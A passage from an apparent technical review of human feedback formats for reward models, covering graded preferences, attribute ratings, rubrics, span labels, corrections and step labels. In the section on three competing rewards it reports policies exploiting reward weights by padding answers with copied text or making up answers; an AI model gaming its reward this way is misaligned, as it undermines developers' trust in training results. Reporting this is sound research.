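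Liu and colleagues propose telling labellers that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the output. This gives all labellers the same scale, but it also asks them to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. A labeller who prefers B but suspects that most people would prefer A should now choose A. The experiments had no human participants, so they don't show whether people can predict a population's preferences to within one grade.

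A grade also doesn't distinguish how strongly labellers prefer an output from how many of them prefer it, and a preference can be both mild and universal. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, told labellers to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal outputs and to call it slightly better. If every labeller obeys, 100% of them prefer the shorter output, and a target of 75% is wrong as a forecast. It may still train a better policy than a target of 100% would, because it stops a trivial difference from earning a large reward.

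Evidence from human labellers supports only part of what the losses assume. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a later dataset from the same company, by setting aside one labeller's judgement and keeping the pairs on which all the remaining labellers agreed. The stronger their grades, the more likely the missing labeller was to prefer the same output. The grades therefore carry information, but the audit did not establish that they are evenly spaced, as margins of 1, 2 and 3 assume, or that they match any particular probability, as a soft target requires.

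The weaker grades may carry little information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers on a five-point scale, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Their "slightly better" verdicts were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on pairs marked "much better". The sample is small, but if people often reverse a slight preference within days, 75% may be too high a target for that grade. A developer can check this by giving some pairs to a second labeller and counting how often the two labellers agree at each grade.

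### Ratings of separate qualities

Attribute ratings replace the comparison with scores for each output. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset has 10,000 prompts with two outputs each. Three to five labellers scored every output from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and NVIDIA averaged the scores after removing outliers.

A reward model trained on these ratings outputs five numbers instead of one. It learns by regression, which means training reduces the squared difference between predicted and actual scores. If it predicts 2.5 for correctness and the labellers gave 4, the loss is 2.25, and training raises the prediction. Once the prediction reaches 4, the loss is zero and training stops raising it. Computing the loss doesn't require a second output for the same prompt.

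Ratings therefore fix a zero point, which comparisons and rankings cannot do. To the extent that labellers apply the scale consistently, a predicted helpfulness of 4 means perfectly helpful whatever the prompt, so a developer can filter training data with a cut-off score. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' best comparison-trained reward model gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7 on RewardBench, and an output scoring −15 was as likely to be the preferred one as the rejected one.

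Training a policy requires a single reward, so the developer has to combine the five scores, normally as a weighted sum. A negative weight on verbosity, for example, penalises long outputs. The same ratings can serve different purposes with different weights, but someone has to choose the weights. Wang and colleagues tried every combination of weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million in all, and kept the one that scored highest on RewardBench. They also used RewardBench as their test, so the search inflated the result. Even so, the five-attribute model scored 92.4, slightly below the 93.0 of a model trained on helpfulness alone.

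This may be because helpfulness already covers most of what labellers care about. The labellers also wrote reasons for their preferences, and an AI model sorted these by topic. It found helpfulness in 78% of them, correctness in 61%, coherence in 30%, verbosity in 24% and complexity in 8%. By this measure, a complexity score adds almost nothing to a prediction of overall preference, though it could still be useful to a developer who wants to control complexity.

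### The same outputs labelled in both formats

Ratings and preferences are usually compared using datasets with different prompts and outputs, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference in results comes from the format or the data. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same HelpSteer2 outputs. After rating the two outputs for a prompt, labellers also said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not choose a tie, but they could mark pairs in which neither output was valid.

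The researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair, treating grades that favored one output as positive and grades that favored the other as negative. They discarded a pair if the three grades were more than two points apart or if the average rounded to zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training. Filtering raised agreement from a weighted kappa of 0.49 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some increase was inevitable because the filter removes disagreement.

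The two formats largely matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between the graded preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But when both outputs had the same helpfulness score, labellers preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparison picked up differences too fine for a five-point rating.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The overall score is the average across RewardBench's four categories. The second column shows the score for the category in which the reward model must pick the better of two good answers.

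| Training | Overall | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Comparisons, no grade | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Comparisons, grade as margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Comparisons, grade as weight | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness first, then comparisons, no grade | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Helpfulness first, then grade as margin | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Helpfulness first, then grade as weight | 93.7 | 85.7 |

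The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0, and the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. This 0.3-point gap is smaller than sampling error alone, which is about half a point with 2,985 test pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the label.

Grades worked better as weights than as margins, and the earlier table of pushes suggests why. A margin of 3 still pushes at half strength when the winner is already 3 points ahead, and it never pushes harder than 1, even when the reward model has the pair badly wrong. A weight of 3 pushes only weakly in the first case and up to three times as hard in the second. Weighting also gives the least influence to slight preferences, where labellers make the most mistakes according to Wang and colleagues. They did not test soft targets.

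Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave the best result, 93.7, while the reverse order gave 92.2. The researchers then raised the best score to 94.1 by moving the network's weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them. A second stage that used pairs made from the old helpfulness ratings scored 92.9, so it added nothing. This is good evidence that the comparisons held new information, which fits the finding that 45.5% of equal ratings hid a preference.

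The combined model's result doesn't show that two formats are better than one at equal labelling effort. That model used both sets of labels, and the researchers didn't test putting the extra effort into more ratings or more comparisons instead. The labellers had also scored both outputs on five qualities before comparing them, which may have made their comparisons more careful than usual. The researchers chose which version of each model to report by its RewardBench score, which makes differences of a few tenths even harder to trust.

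The effect on policies is less clear. Wang and colleagues trained three policies by DPO on the same comparisons:

| DPO training data and loss | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, no grade | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Comparisons, grade as margin | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Comparisons, grade as weight | 41.0% | 52.9% |
| Helpfulness ratings turned into pairs, no grade | 32.6% | 47.7% |

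The grade made no detectable difference on AlpacaEval 2, where the standard error was 1.7 points. Converting ratings into pairs, instead of collecting comparisons directly, produced a policy that scored 8 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 and 5 points lower on Arena-Hard. The researchers did not train a policy on each of the reward models, so accuracy is the only evidence for the combined model's advantage. The training algorithm had a far larger effect than any grade. With the best reward model, PPO reached 58.6% on Arena-Hard, while REINFORCE, a simpler form of reinforcement learning, reached 85.0%.

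Wang and colleagues warn that none of these differences would show up with poor labels. Earlier work had trained reward models from Llama 3 70B on three older datasets, and none scored above 60% on the hard chat category, where guessing gets 50%. With HelpSteer2's ratings, the figure was above 80%. Their filtering experiments also show the effect of label quality. Putting back the pairs with widely scattered grades lowered the best model's score by 1.0 point, and using every grade instead of the three most similar lowered it by another 0.4. The combined drop of 1.4 points is larger than the 1.2-point gap between the best use of the grade and ignoring it. A study that finds no benefit from a richer format may therefore have found none because its labels were poor. However, filtering also removed the close pairs, where ties and weak grades would have been most useful.

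### Rubrics and checklists

Fixed attributes are the same for every prompt, but a limerick and an answer to a tax question can go wrong in different ways. Much work in 2025 and 2026 instead uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria, often written for one prompt, that a judge applies one at a time. A checklist is a rubric with yes-or-no items. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains models that answer questions about images. An AI judge gives no credit, half credit or full credit on each criterion. The method repeats this three times and takes the median score. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores across criteria.

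For the question about the blue sky, a rubric might give a weight of 3 to the correct cause, 2 to using two sentences and 1 to good writing. Output A is accurate but stiff, so it gets 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. Output B is elegant but only half right about the cause, so it gets 1.5 + 2 + 1 = 4.5. If good writing had a weight of 2 instead, B would win 5.5 to 5. A rubric makes each judgment easier to check, but the overall ranking still depends on the weights.

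*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) sets out formally what separate verdicts on each criterion add. The overall quality gap between two outputs is the gap on one criterion, multiplied by its weight, plus the total contribution of all the others. Suppose A is ahead by 1 on accuracy, which has a weight of 0.2, and the other criteria together contribute 0.3 in B's favour. A labeller following the logistic formula picks A 73% of the time when asked about accuracy alone, but 48% of the time when asked which output is better overall. The overall verdict doesn't show that accuracy counted in A's favour.

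The argument is sound for one label but weaker for thousands, because a reward model can infer from them how much accuracy and style each count, provided that the two vary independently. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) makes this inference explicit by learning the weights of its criteria from preference pairs. It also revises the criteria using the pairs that are hardest to separate, and selects the relevant criteria for each new prompt. People may find it easier to make overall comparisons than to set the weights themselves.

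A list of criteria can also leave out something that matters. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey that argues for rubrics over single scores, cites a proof by Gupta and colleagues that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true reward that the set completely fails to capture. The survey uses this proof against single scores, but the theorem, as the survey states it, is about criteria, so it applies at least as much to rubrics. A labeller who compares two outputs as wholes can react to a fault missing from the list.

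Direct comparisons suggest that rubric rewards and overall-preference rewards work best together. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a rubric reward, with a reward model of overall preference, and with several combinations of the two, and tested the results on a newer version of Arena-Hard. The overall-preference reward added a strong signal to the rubric reward. The policy did better when the method removed the overlap between the scores before combining them, so that it did not count the same virtue twice. The overall-preference reward came from a separate model trained on its own preference data, so the combination, like the one in HelpSteer2-Preference, used more labels as well as a second format.

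Bad criteria can make a reward model less accurate than no criteria at all. *C2* (2026) found that a reward model that reasons before it judges, trained on binary preferences, became less accurate when it wrote its own rubrics. *C2* fixed this by training on examples of both helpful and misleading rubrics, built from about 5,000 binary comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 78.5%, matching the plain reward model supplied with rubrics from a model four times larger. No labeller had to write or score criteria, so the benefit of detailed criteria here came from binary labels.

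## Marking good and bad passages in a long output

A correctness rating of 2 out of 4 shows that part of an output is wrong, but not which part. If nine sentences out of ten are sound, training on the rating makes all ten less likely, and only averaging over many outputs can isolate the kind of sentence that caused the low score. To make a span label, the labeller marks a passage and says what is wrong with it. Developers can turn the mark into a separate reward for that passage, or rewrite the passage and use the old and new versions as a preference pair.

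### From a mark to a reward

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used marks as rewards. Their policy, the small language model T5-large, answered factual questions from Wikipedia passages supplied with the prompt. Labellers looked for three types of error, and each type had its own unit of text and its own reward model:

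| Error | Unit of text | Weight of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence, ending at a comma, semicolon or full stop | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole output | 0.3 |

In one of their examples, the question is which three gases are most common in Earth's atmosphere. The output begins with a sentence defining the atmosphere as a layer of gases held in place by gravity. It then lists nitrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide, although the third gas is argon. A labeller marks the opening sentence as irrelevant and the claim about carbon dioxide as false, and records that argon is missing.

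Whether the labeller marked two words or the whole sentence about carbon dioxide, the training data records that the fourth sentence contains a factual error. The factual reward model, a classifier, learns to predict an error for that sentence and none for the sentences about nitrogen and oxygen. It learns nothing from the opening sentence, because labellers did not check the facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant. The relevance model learns in the same way, but from sub-sentences.

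Completeness needs a different method because labellers can't mark information that is missing from an output. Labellers also rewrote each output to correct its errors. A program matched each part of the corrected version to the most similar sentence in the Wikipedia passages, producing a list of sentences that a complete answer draws on. It then compared pairs of new outputs from the policy and labelled the one that covered more of the list as better. The completeness model was trained on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

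During reinforcement learning, the relevance and factual models give +1 to a segment without an error and −1 to a segment with one. Each reward arrives at the last token of its segment:

reward at token t = Σ (weight × reward of the segment ending at t) − β log(π(token)/π₀(token)).

The sum covers every reward model whose segment ends at that token. In the middle of a segment, only the KL penalty remains. If the reward models judge the example correctly, the policy gets these rewards before the penalty:

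| End of | Relevance | Facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence about the atmosphere | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Each of the first two parts of the nitrogen sentence | +0.3 | | +0.3 |
| Nitrogen sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Oxygen sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Carbon dioxide sentence | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The last token also gets 0.3 times the completeness score. PPO passes part of each reward back to earlier tokens, but at the setting Wu and colleagues chose, the share shrinks by at least 5% per token, so a token twenty places earlier gets at most 36% of the reward. The penalty for the false sentence therefore falls mostly on that sentence's own tokens.

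### Three rewards that pull against each other

The irrelevant opening sentence still earns +0.2, because it is true and facts have a higher weight than relevance. A policy can therefore gain by padding its answers with accurate text. To see how the three rewards interact, Wu and colleagues removed them one at a time. The reward models themselves supplied the scores in this table:

| Rewards used in training | Sub-sentences without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
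|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without facts | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, every accurate sentence added 0.5 to the total reward, even if it was useless, and the policy copied long stretches of the Wikipedia passages. Without the factual reward, an irrelevant sentence lowered the total by 0.3, with no gain for accuracy. The policy then answered the question directly, ignored the passages and made up many of its answers.

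Small changes in the weights also had large effects. On the test questions, raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average length from 110 to 75 and lowered the share of sentences without a factual error from 86% to 76%. That ten-point drop is nearly three times the 3.5-point advantage of span labels over comparisons on the same measure. As with attribute ratings, the labels don't determine how much each kind of error should count, so Wu and colleagues chose the weights by searching over many combinations.

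The conflict between accuracy and completeness persists in larger models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found that strict rewards for supported claims led policies to answer less, while rewards for coverage alone weakened the support for their claims. A soft combination of rewards for support, coverage and relevance gave the best balance.

### Six minutes of marks or six minutes of comparisons

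Wu and colleagues came unusually close to comparing the two kinds of label at equal labelling effort. Labellers from the same pool marked and corrected one output per question, and also compared four outputs per question in pairs, with ties allowed. Each task took about six minutes per question and paid about $1.65. The four outputs gave six overlapping comparisons, which carry about as much information as four independent ones. Each kind of label covered about 2,800 training questions.

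Labellers then judged answers to 200 test questions. The policy trained on span labels made fewer relevance errors and fewer factual errors than the policy trained on comparisons. The span-label policy's answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and the two tied in the rest. If neither policy tended to give more complete answers, a gap at least this large would appear only about one time in eighty.

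Labellers' overall preferences were much closer. They preferred the span-trained policy's output on 30.5% of questions and the comparison-trained policy's on 24.5%, and called the other 45% ties. That is 61 wins to 49, and a gap at least this wide would occur about 30% of the time if the two policies were equally good. The trial therefore shows that span labels reduced the errors they targeted, but not that people preferred the resulting answers.

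Part of the explanation may be that the error counts follow the same definitions as the span labels, so they measure what the span-trained policy was optimising. The comparison-trained policy had no separate reward for relevance and made more relevance errors than the starting policy, but many of these may have been extra details that readers didn't mind.

People took about 15 minutes to write a full answer, much longer than they took to give either kind of label. Even so, the span-trained policy was more factual than a model trained to imitate human answers to all 3,853 training questions.

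### What the reward models could predict

The completeness model picked the right output in 70.9% of its test pairs, while the reward model trained on overall preferences did so in 57.2%. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their view that judging a long output as a whole is more ambiguous and subjective than looking for one kind of error.

The two figures aren't a fair test of that view, because the models predict different things from labels made in different ways. A person chose the winner of each preference pair and could weigh relevance, facts and completeness differently from one pair to the next. The completeness labels came from a program that matched text to a list of sentences. Because these labels follow one rule, they should be easier for a model to predict. There were also fewer completeness pairs than preference pairs (6,821 compared with 14,981), so the difference does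 not come from a larger dataset. To isolate the effect of the narrower question, people would have to compare the same outputs twice, once for completeness and once overall.

The reward model trained on comparisons agreed with labellers only 57.2% of the time, compared with about 70% for InstructGPT's reward models. The comparisons may have been hard to learn from because all four outputs came from the same small policy and were often similar in quality. The trial's reward models were also small. Span labels reduced errors more than comparisons did, but this result calls for caution because a stronger reward model trained on comparisons might have narrowed the gap.

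The classifiers for passages weren't very accurate either. The relevance model correctly classified 69.6% of sub-sentences, and the factual model 77.8% of sentences. On the training data, a model that never predicted an error would have been right for 52% of sub-sentences on relevance and 68% of sentences on facts. Wu and colleagues checked 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all concerned background information that was related to the question but didn't answer it.

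### The value of placing the reward

A span-trained policy differs from a comparison-trained one both in the information people supplied and in when the rewards arrived, which was during the output instead of at its end. A second experiment by Wu and colleagues changes only the timing. The policy, GPT-2 large, continued sentences from the web that tend to provoke toxic text. Wu and colleagues collected no new labels and used an existing classifier called Perspective, trained on millions of human labels, to score the toxicity of the result from 0 to 1.

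In one version, the policy got a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole output. In the other, it got a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the sentence before. Suppose empty text scores 0, and the toxicity score is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.7 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The sentence rewards are then −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1, which add up to −0.6, while the single reward is 0.4. The two totals always differ by 1, so both versions favour the same outputs, but the sentence rewards immediately show that the second sentence added most of the toxicity.

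Wu and colleagues scored the most toxic of four outputs for each prompt. The average score was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster with sentence rewards, and the text stayed more fluent. Sentence rewards may therefore give some of the benefit of span labels without requiring them, if a reward model can score unfinished text. A toxicity classifier can probably do this better than a model of overall quality, which might give an explanation a low score only because it is unfinished.

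Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, made a similar comparison for a 7-billion-parameter model that describes images. They built a table recording which of 160 kinds of object appear in each of 5,000 photographs. An AI model filled in the table and people checked samples of it. A program can then look up every object that a description mentions. Three standard training algorithms used these annotations to give a whole description one reward, which all its tokens shared. The new method instead rewarded each sub-sentence separately:

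- A sub-sentence that mentions an absent object gets a penalty, even if it also mentions objects that are present.
- A sub-sentence that mentions no listed object gets a small penalty, which discourages vague filler.
- Any other sub-sentence gets a reward, mainly for objects that the description hasn't mentioned before.

When a whole output shares one reward, a single invented detail, such as a dog that isn't there, lowers the reward for the true statements around it. The model can avoid this penalty by saying less. In tests of detailed description, the model stated about 42 separate facts per output before training, and two of the whole-output methods cut this to 32 and 24. A combined score for accuracy and coverage fell from 76.5 before training to between 61.1 and 69.9 with whole-output rewards, but rose to 82.8 with sub-sentence rewards.

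The rules for sub-sentences also reward coverage directly, so the placement of the reward isn't the only difference. But when Long and colleagues rewarded whole descriptions for both accuracy and coverage, the policy mentioned more of the objects that were present, and its share of invented objects rose to 17%. Training was unstable when each object was rewarded separately. A segment apparently has to be short enough to separate good text from bad and long enough to make sense.

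Span labels may add little if a developer wants only one score for the whole output. *HARPO* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model to detect unsupported claims, once with only a verdict on each whole output and once with span labels as well. Its data came from RAGTruth, which *SOPO* (2026) describes as pairing source documents and AI outputs with spans that people marked as unsupported. Span labels raised the model's F1 for locating bad passages from 44.4% to 50.4%, where F1 combines the share of flagged text that is wrong with the share of wrong text that is flagged. F1 for judging whole outputs rose only from 77.4% to 78.1%. On questions and answers, a model trained to imitate correct markings located passages better than the reward model trained with span labels, at 61.3% compared with 53.6%.

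Span labels can also serve as an extra training task for an ordinary reward model. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) describes a reward model for grammar correction whose loss adds a span term to the usual pairwise loss. Marks, needed only during training, show where the original sentence has errors, and the model learns to judge whether a proposed correction fixes them. This is meant to stop the model from rewarding text that merely sounds fluent.

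### Correcting the bad passage

Labellers who know that a passage is wrong often know what it should say. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked people to correct false statements in a model's answers about images. They collected about 1,400 corrected outputs, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments each. Each corrected output forms a preference pair with the original. The correction is nearly the only difference between the two, whereas independently written outputs can also differ in length, style and word choice.

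Training used a version of DPO that gives more weight to the corrected text. Ordinary DPO scores an output by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. In this version,

log π(output) = [Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ Σ log p(corrected tokens)] / N,

where γ is 5 and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones. If labellers correct 6 of 60 tokens, those 6 make up 36% of the score instead of 10%.

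The policy with the full method made false statements in 55.5% of its outputs on a test of 146 prompts, compared with 74.7% for the base model. People judged these outputs too, and the table shows where the gain came from:

| Training | Outputs with a false statement | Number out of 146 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.7% | 109 |
| Ordinary question-answering data only | 65.1% | 95 |
| The same, then corrections with plain DPO | 57.5% | 84 |
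| The same, then corrections with extra weight | 55.5% | 81 |

Existing question-answering data accounts for half of the 28-output improvement, the corrections for 11 outputs, and the extra weight for only three, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The corrected pairs may already focus training on the corrections without the extra weight, because the text before a correction is identical in both versions and cancels out of the DPO loss.

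Yu and colleagues also tested their corrections against 2,200 human comparisons from another project. Their policy, trained on only 200 corrections, made false statements about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many comparisons. They did not report labelling time, but correcting an average of 2.65 passages must take longer than choosing between two outputs, so the advantage per hour of labelling is smaller than tenfold.

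### Liked and disliked passages

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had the model do the rewriting. They chose restaurant and business reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers, and had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about each document. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote two outputs for each question. Four labellers then highlighted passages they liked or disliked in both outputs, ticked reasons from a list of 39, and said which output they preferred.

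The final dataset has marks on 277 outputs. On average, labellers marked 0.5 liked passages and 4.7 disliked passages per output, and gave 3.8 reasons for each mark. The marks cover about 115,000 words in total, or roughly 80 words each, so many were closer in length to paragraphs than to phrases.

Llama then revised each output using the marks, the reasons and the source document. It had to fix one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. An output with five disliked passages became a chain of six versions, and each two consecutive versions formed a preference pair. A program rejected chains in which a single step changed several separate places.

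Labellers took an average of 455 seconds to mark two outputs and then compare them, 9% longer than the 419 seconds they took to compare them without marks. The difference was probably small because they had to read two long outputs and find their faults in either case. A comparison alone gives one preference pair, while marking and comparing can give an average of 10.4, or one every 44 seconds.

CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama on several kinds of pairs and tested the policies on new prompts. Four people made 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and an AI judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The table gives Elo ratings, which are rescaled Bradley–Terry scores. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. The brackets give a 95% interval for each policy's difference from the best one.

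| Training | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 (−305 to −71) | 1355 (−314 to −223) |
| Imitation of fully revised outputs | 1377 (−310 to −70) | 1353 (−313 to −234) |
| Comparisons of two original outputs | 1465 (−247 to −4) | 1376 (−291 to −207) |
| Original against its first revision | 1525 (−183 to +52) | 1435 (−232 to −147) |
| Original against its full revision | 1612 (−155 to +52) | 1617 (−57 to +31) |
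| A sample of 277 single steps | 1620 (−120 to +105) | 1602 (−76 to +28) |
| All 1,303 single steps | 1634 | 1629 |

With human judges, the best policy leads the comparison-trained policy by 169 points, equivalent to winning 73% of the time. The interval runs from 51% to 81%, so it barely excludes a tie. With the AI judge, the lead is clearer, at 81%.

The extra pairs contributed almost nothing. A model trained on all 1,303 steps scored only 14 points higher with human judges than one trained on 277 of them, and training on full revisions worked about as well. The low cost per pair is therefore not a real advantage, and CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs. A developer could skip the intermediate steps and ask the model to fix everything at once.

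First revisions did worse than the sample of steps, although both sets contain 277 single edits. This is probably because the model worked from left to right, so first revisions mostly improve the beginnings of outputs, while the sample includes edits from every part.

### How much of the gain comes from the marks

Every policy except the comparison baseline learned to imitate the fully revised outputs before learning from revised pairs. Imitation alone did not improve the model, which had an Elo rating of 1377 compared with 1383 for the untrained model, so it is unlikely to explain a lead of 169 points. It could still have made the later preference training more effective, but nobody tested this by training on comparisons after the same imitation stage.

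The effect of the marks is harder to separate from the effect of the rewriting. In the baseline, the policy learns from two of its own outputs, which are often similar in quality. With revisions, it learns from text that it could write only on a second attempt, with instructions. That difference alone might produce a better policy, even if the instructions were poor. CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test revisions that Llama made without any marks, or with marks from another AI model, and they leave AI feedback to future work. Their result supports the whole procedure of marking, rewriting and training, but it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on people having marked the passages.

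Revised pairs also need a suitable loss. With ordinary DPO, training on single steps could collapse and leave the policy completely degenerate. The DPO loss can fall even while the preferred output becomes less likely. This is a greater risk with near-identical pairs, because making the old version less likely tends to make the text it shares with the new one less likely too. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses for each kind of pair, including some designed for near-identical outputs, and kept the one that did best on validation data. Ordinary DPO did best only for the original comparisons. The failure isn't inevitable, since Yu and colleagues got good results with ordinary DPO on corrected outputs. Their pairs usually contained several corrections, all made by people.

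A single revision may not improve the output. If the model changes the tone or argument of one paragraph but not the next, the result can be less coherent than the original, yet the pair still trains the policy to prefer it. This is less likely with full revisions, which is another reason to use them.

### Whether labellers mark the same passages

The two main studies of span labels seem to give different results on how reliable the labels are. Wu and colleagues had two people label each of 300 outputs. The pairs agreed on whether a sub-sentence contained a relevance error in 83% of cases, on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%, and on whether the output was complete in 85%. CH-Wang and colleagues had all four labellers judge the same 100 items and found negligible agreement on exact spans and reasons. Agreement was moderate when the labellers compared the two outputs, with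 a Fleiss kappa of 0.47.

The different units explain much of the contrast. If one labeller marks "carbon dioxide" and another marks the whole sentence, they disagree about the exact span but agree that the sentence contains a factual error. Agreement on exact boundaries was low in Wu and colleagues' data as well, which is why they trained their reward models on sentences and sub-sentences. Percentages also look higher than kappas because they include agreement by chance. About half the sub-sentences in the training data contained a relevance error, so two labellers marking at random would agree half the time. On that basis, 83% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.65.

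The labellers also had different tasks. Wu and colleagues asked for every error, so an unmarked sentence counted as error-free. CH-Wang and colleagues asked people to highlight what they liked or disliked, without specifying how many passages to mark. A labeller who left a weak paragraph unmarked might still have agreed that it was weak. CH-Wang and colleagues therefore treat variation in the marks as information about the range of people's preferences. This is reasonable when a model uses one person's marks to revise one output, but a reward model that treated every unmarked passage as good would be trained on some wrong labels.

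Whether detailed labelling improves agreement also depends on what labellers are judging. *CQA-Eval* (2025) compared detailed and overall judgements of long answers to medical questions. Labellers agreed more about correctness when they judged it in detail (0.90 and 0.88 in the two detailed formats) than when they gave a single three-point rating (0.74). They agreed less about relevance in the detailed formats (0.32 and 0.29) than with the single rating (0.71). A labeller can check a fact in one sentence against a source, but whether the sentence is relevant depends on the rest of the answer and on how much background the reader wants.

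Wu and colleagues got much better agreement on relevance than this, probably because their instructions left labellers little to decide by taste. Each labeller saw an answer written by another person and was told to count background information as relevant only if that answer used it. Wu and colleagues say labelling shouldn't require such an answer in practice, but without one, agreement on relevance could be well below 83%.

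## Judging reasoning step by step

Labellers rely less on taste when judging a worked solution in mathematics than when judging an essay, because each line of the solution either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. A step label is a judgement of one such line. Most research on step labels uses problems whose final answer a program can check, so researchers usually compare step labels with labels that mark the final answer right or wrong, rather than with preferences between two outputs.

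None of the experiments below had people compare solutions, so they can't show whether an hour of marking steps is more useful than an hour of comparing. If step labels beat final-answer labels, the location of an error is useful information, and a comparison leaves that information out too. But a program can produce final-answer labels with almost no human effort and applies one standard to every output, whereas people take minutes over a comparison and often disagree.

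### One wrong step

In a class of 30, 20 students scored 80 on a test, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. What was the average? Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, print a model's attempt at this problem, which in shortened form runs:

1. The average is the sum of the scores divided by 30.
2. The sum is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2.
3. That equals 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100.
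4. So the sum is 2,500.
5. 2,500 / 30 = 83.33.

The correct average is 84. Step 3 is wrong because it replaces one of the two scores of 100 with an 80. A final-answer label records only that the solution is wrong. A labeller judging each step marks the first two as correct and the third as incorrect, and then usually stops. Steps 4 and 5 contain no new mistake but start from a wrong sum, so it is unclear whether to mark them correct or incorrect. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason for recording only the position of the first error.

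Lightman and colleagues had each reasoning step labeled positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable, easy to verify and brings the solution closer. A neutral step, such as a remark that the sum could be done on a calculator, meets the first three conditions but makes no progress. Every other step is negative.

A process reward model reads a solution and, at the end of each step, predicts the probability p that the step is correct. The loss is −log p for a correct step and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one. Suppose the first two steps are correct, the third is wrong, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. Their losses are 0.05, 0.11 and 0.92, so 85% of the total comes from the wrong step. An outcome reward model is trained on whether the final answer is correct. Lightman and colleagues used that label as the target at every token, so if the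 final answer in this example is wrong, the two correct steps are also labelled incorrect.

To choose between whole solutions, a developer must combine the step scores into one. Multiplying them gives the probability that every step is correct, if the model's probabilities are accurate and each is conditional on the earlier steps being correct. The product penalizes long solutions, since ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82 and twenty give 0.67. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' experiment, where the model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems in 500.

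### Two founding experiments

The first large comparison of the two kinds of label found little between them. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, worked at DeepMind with a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Labellers saw a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that the solver would have to undo. Their marks covered 1,560 solutions to 530 problems and gave 9,856 step labels. For each test problem, a policy that had learned to imitate human-written solutions then produced 96 attempts, and a vote or a reward model chose one:

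| Method of choosing | Wrong final answer | Wrong step among solutions with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on the answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

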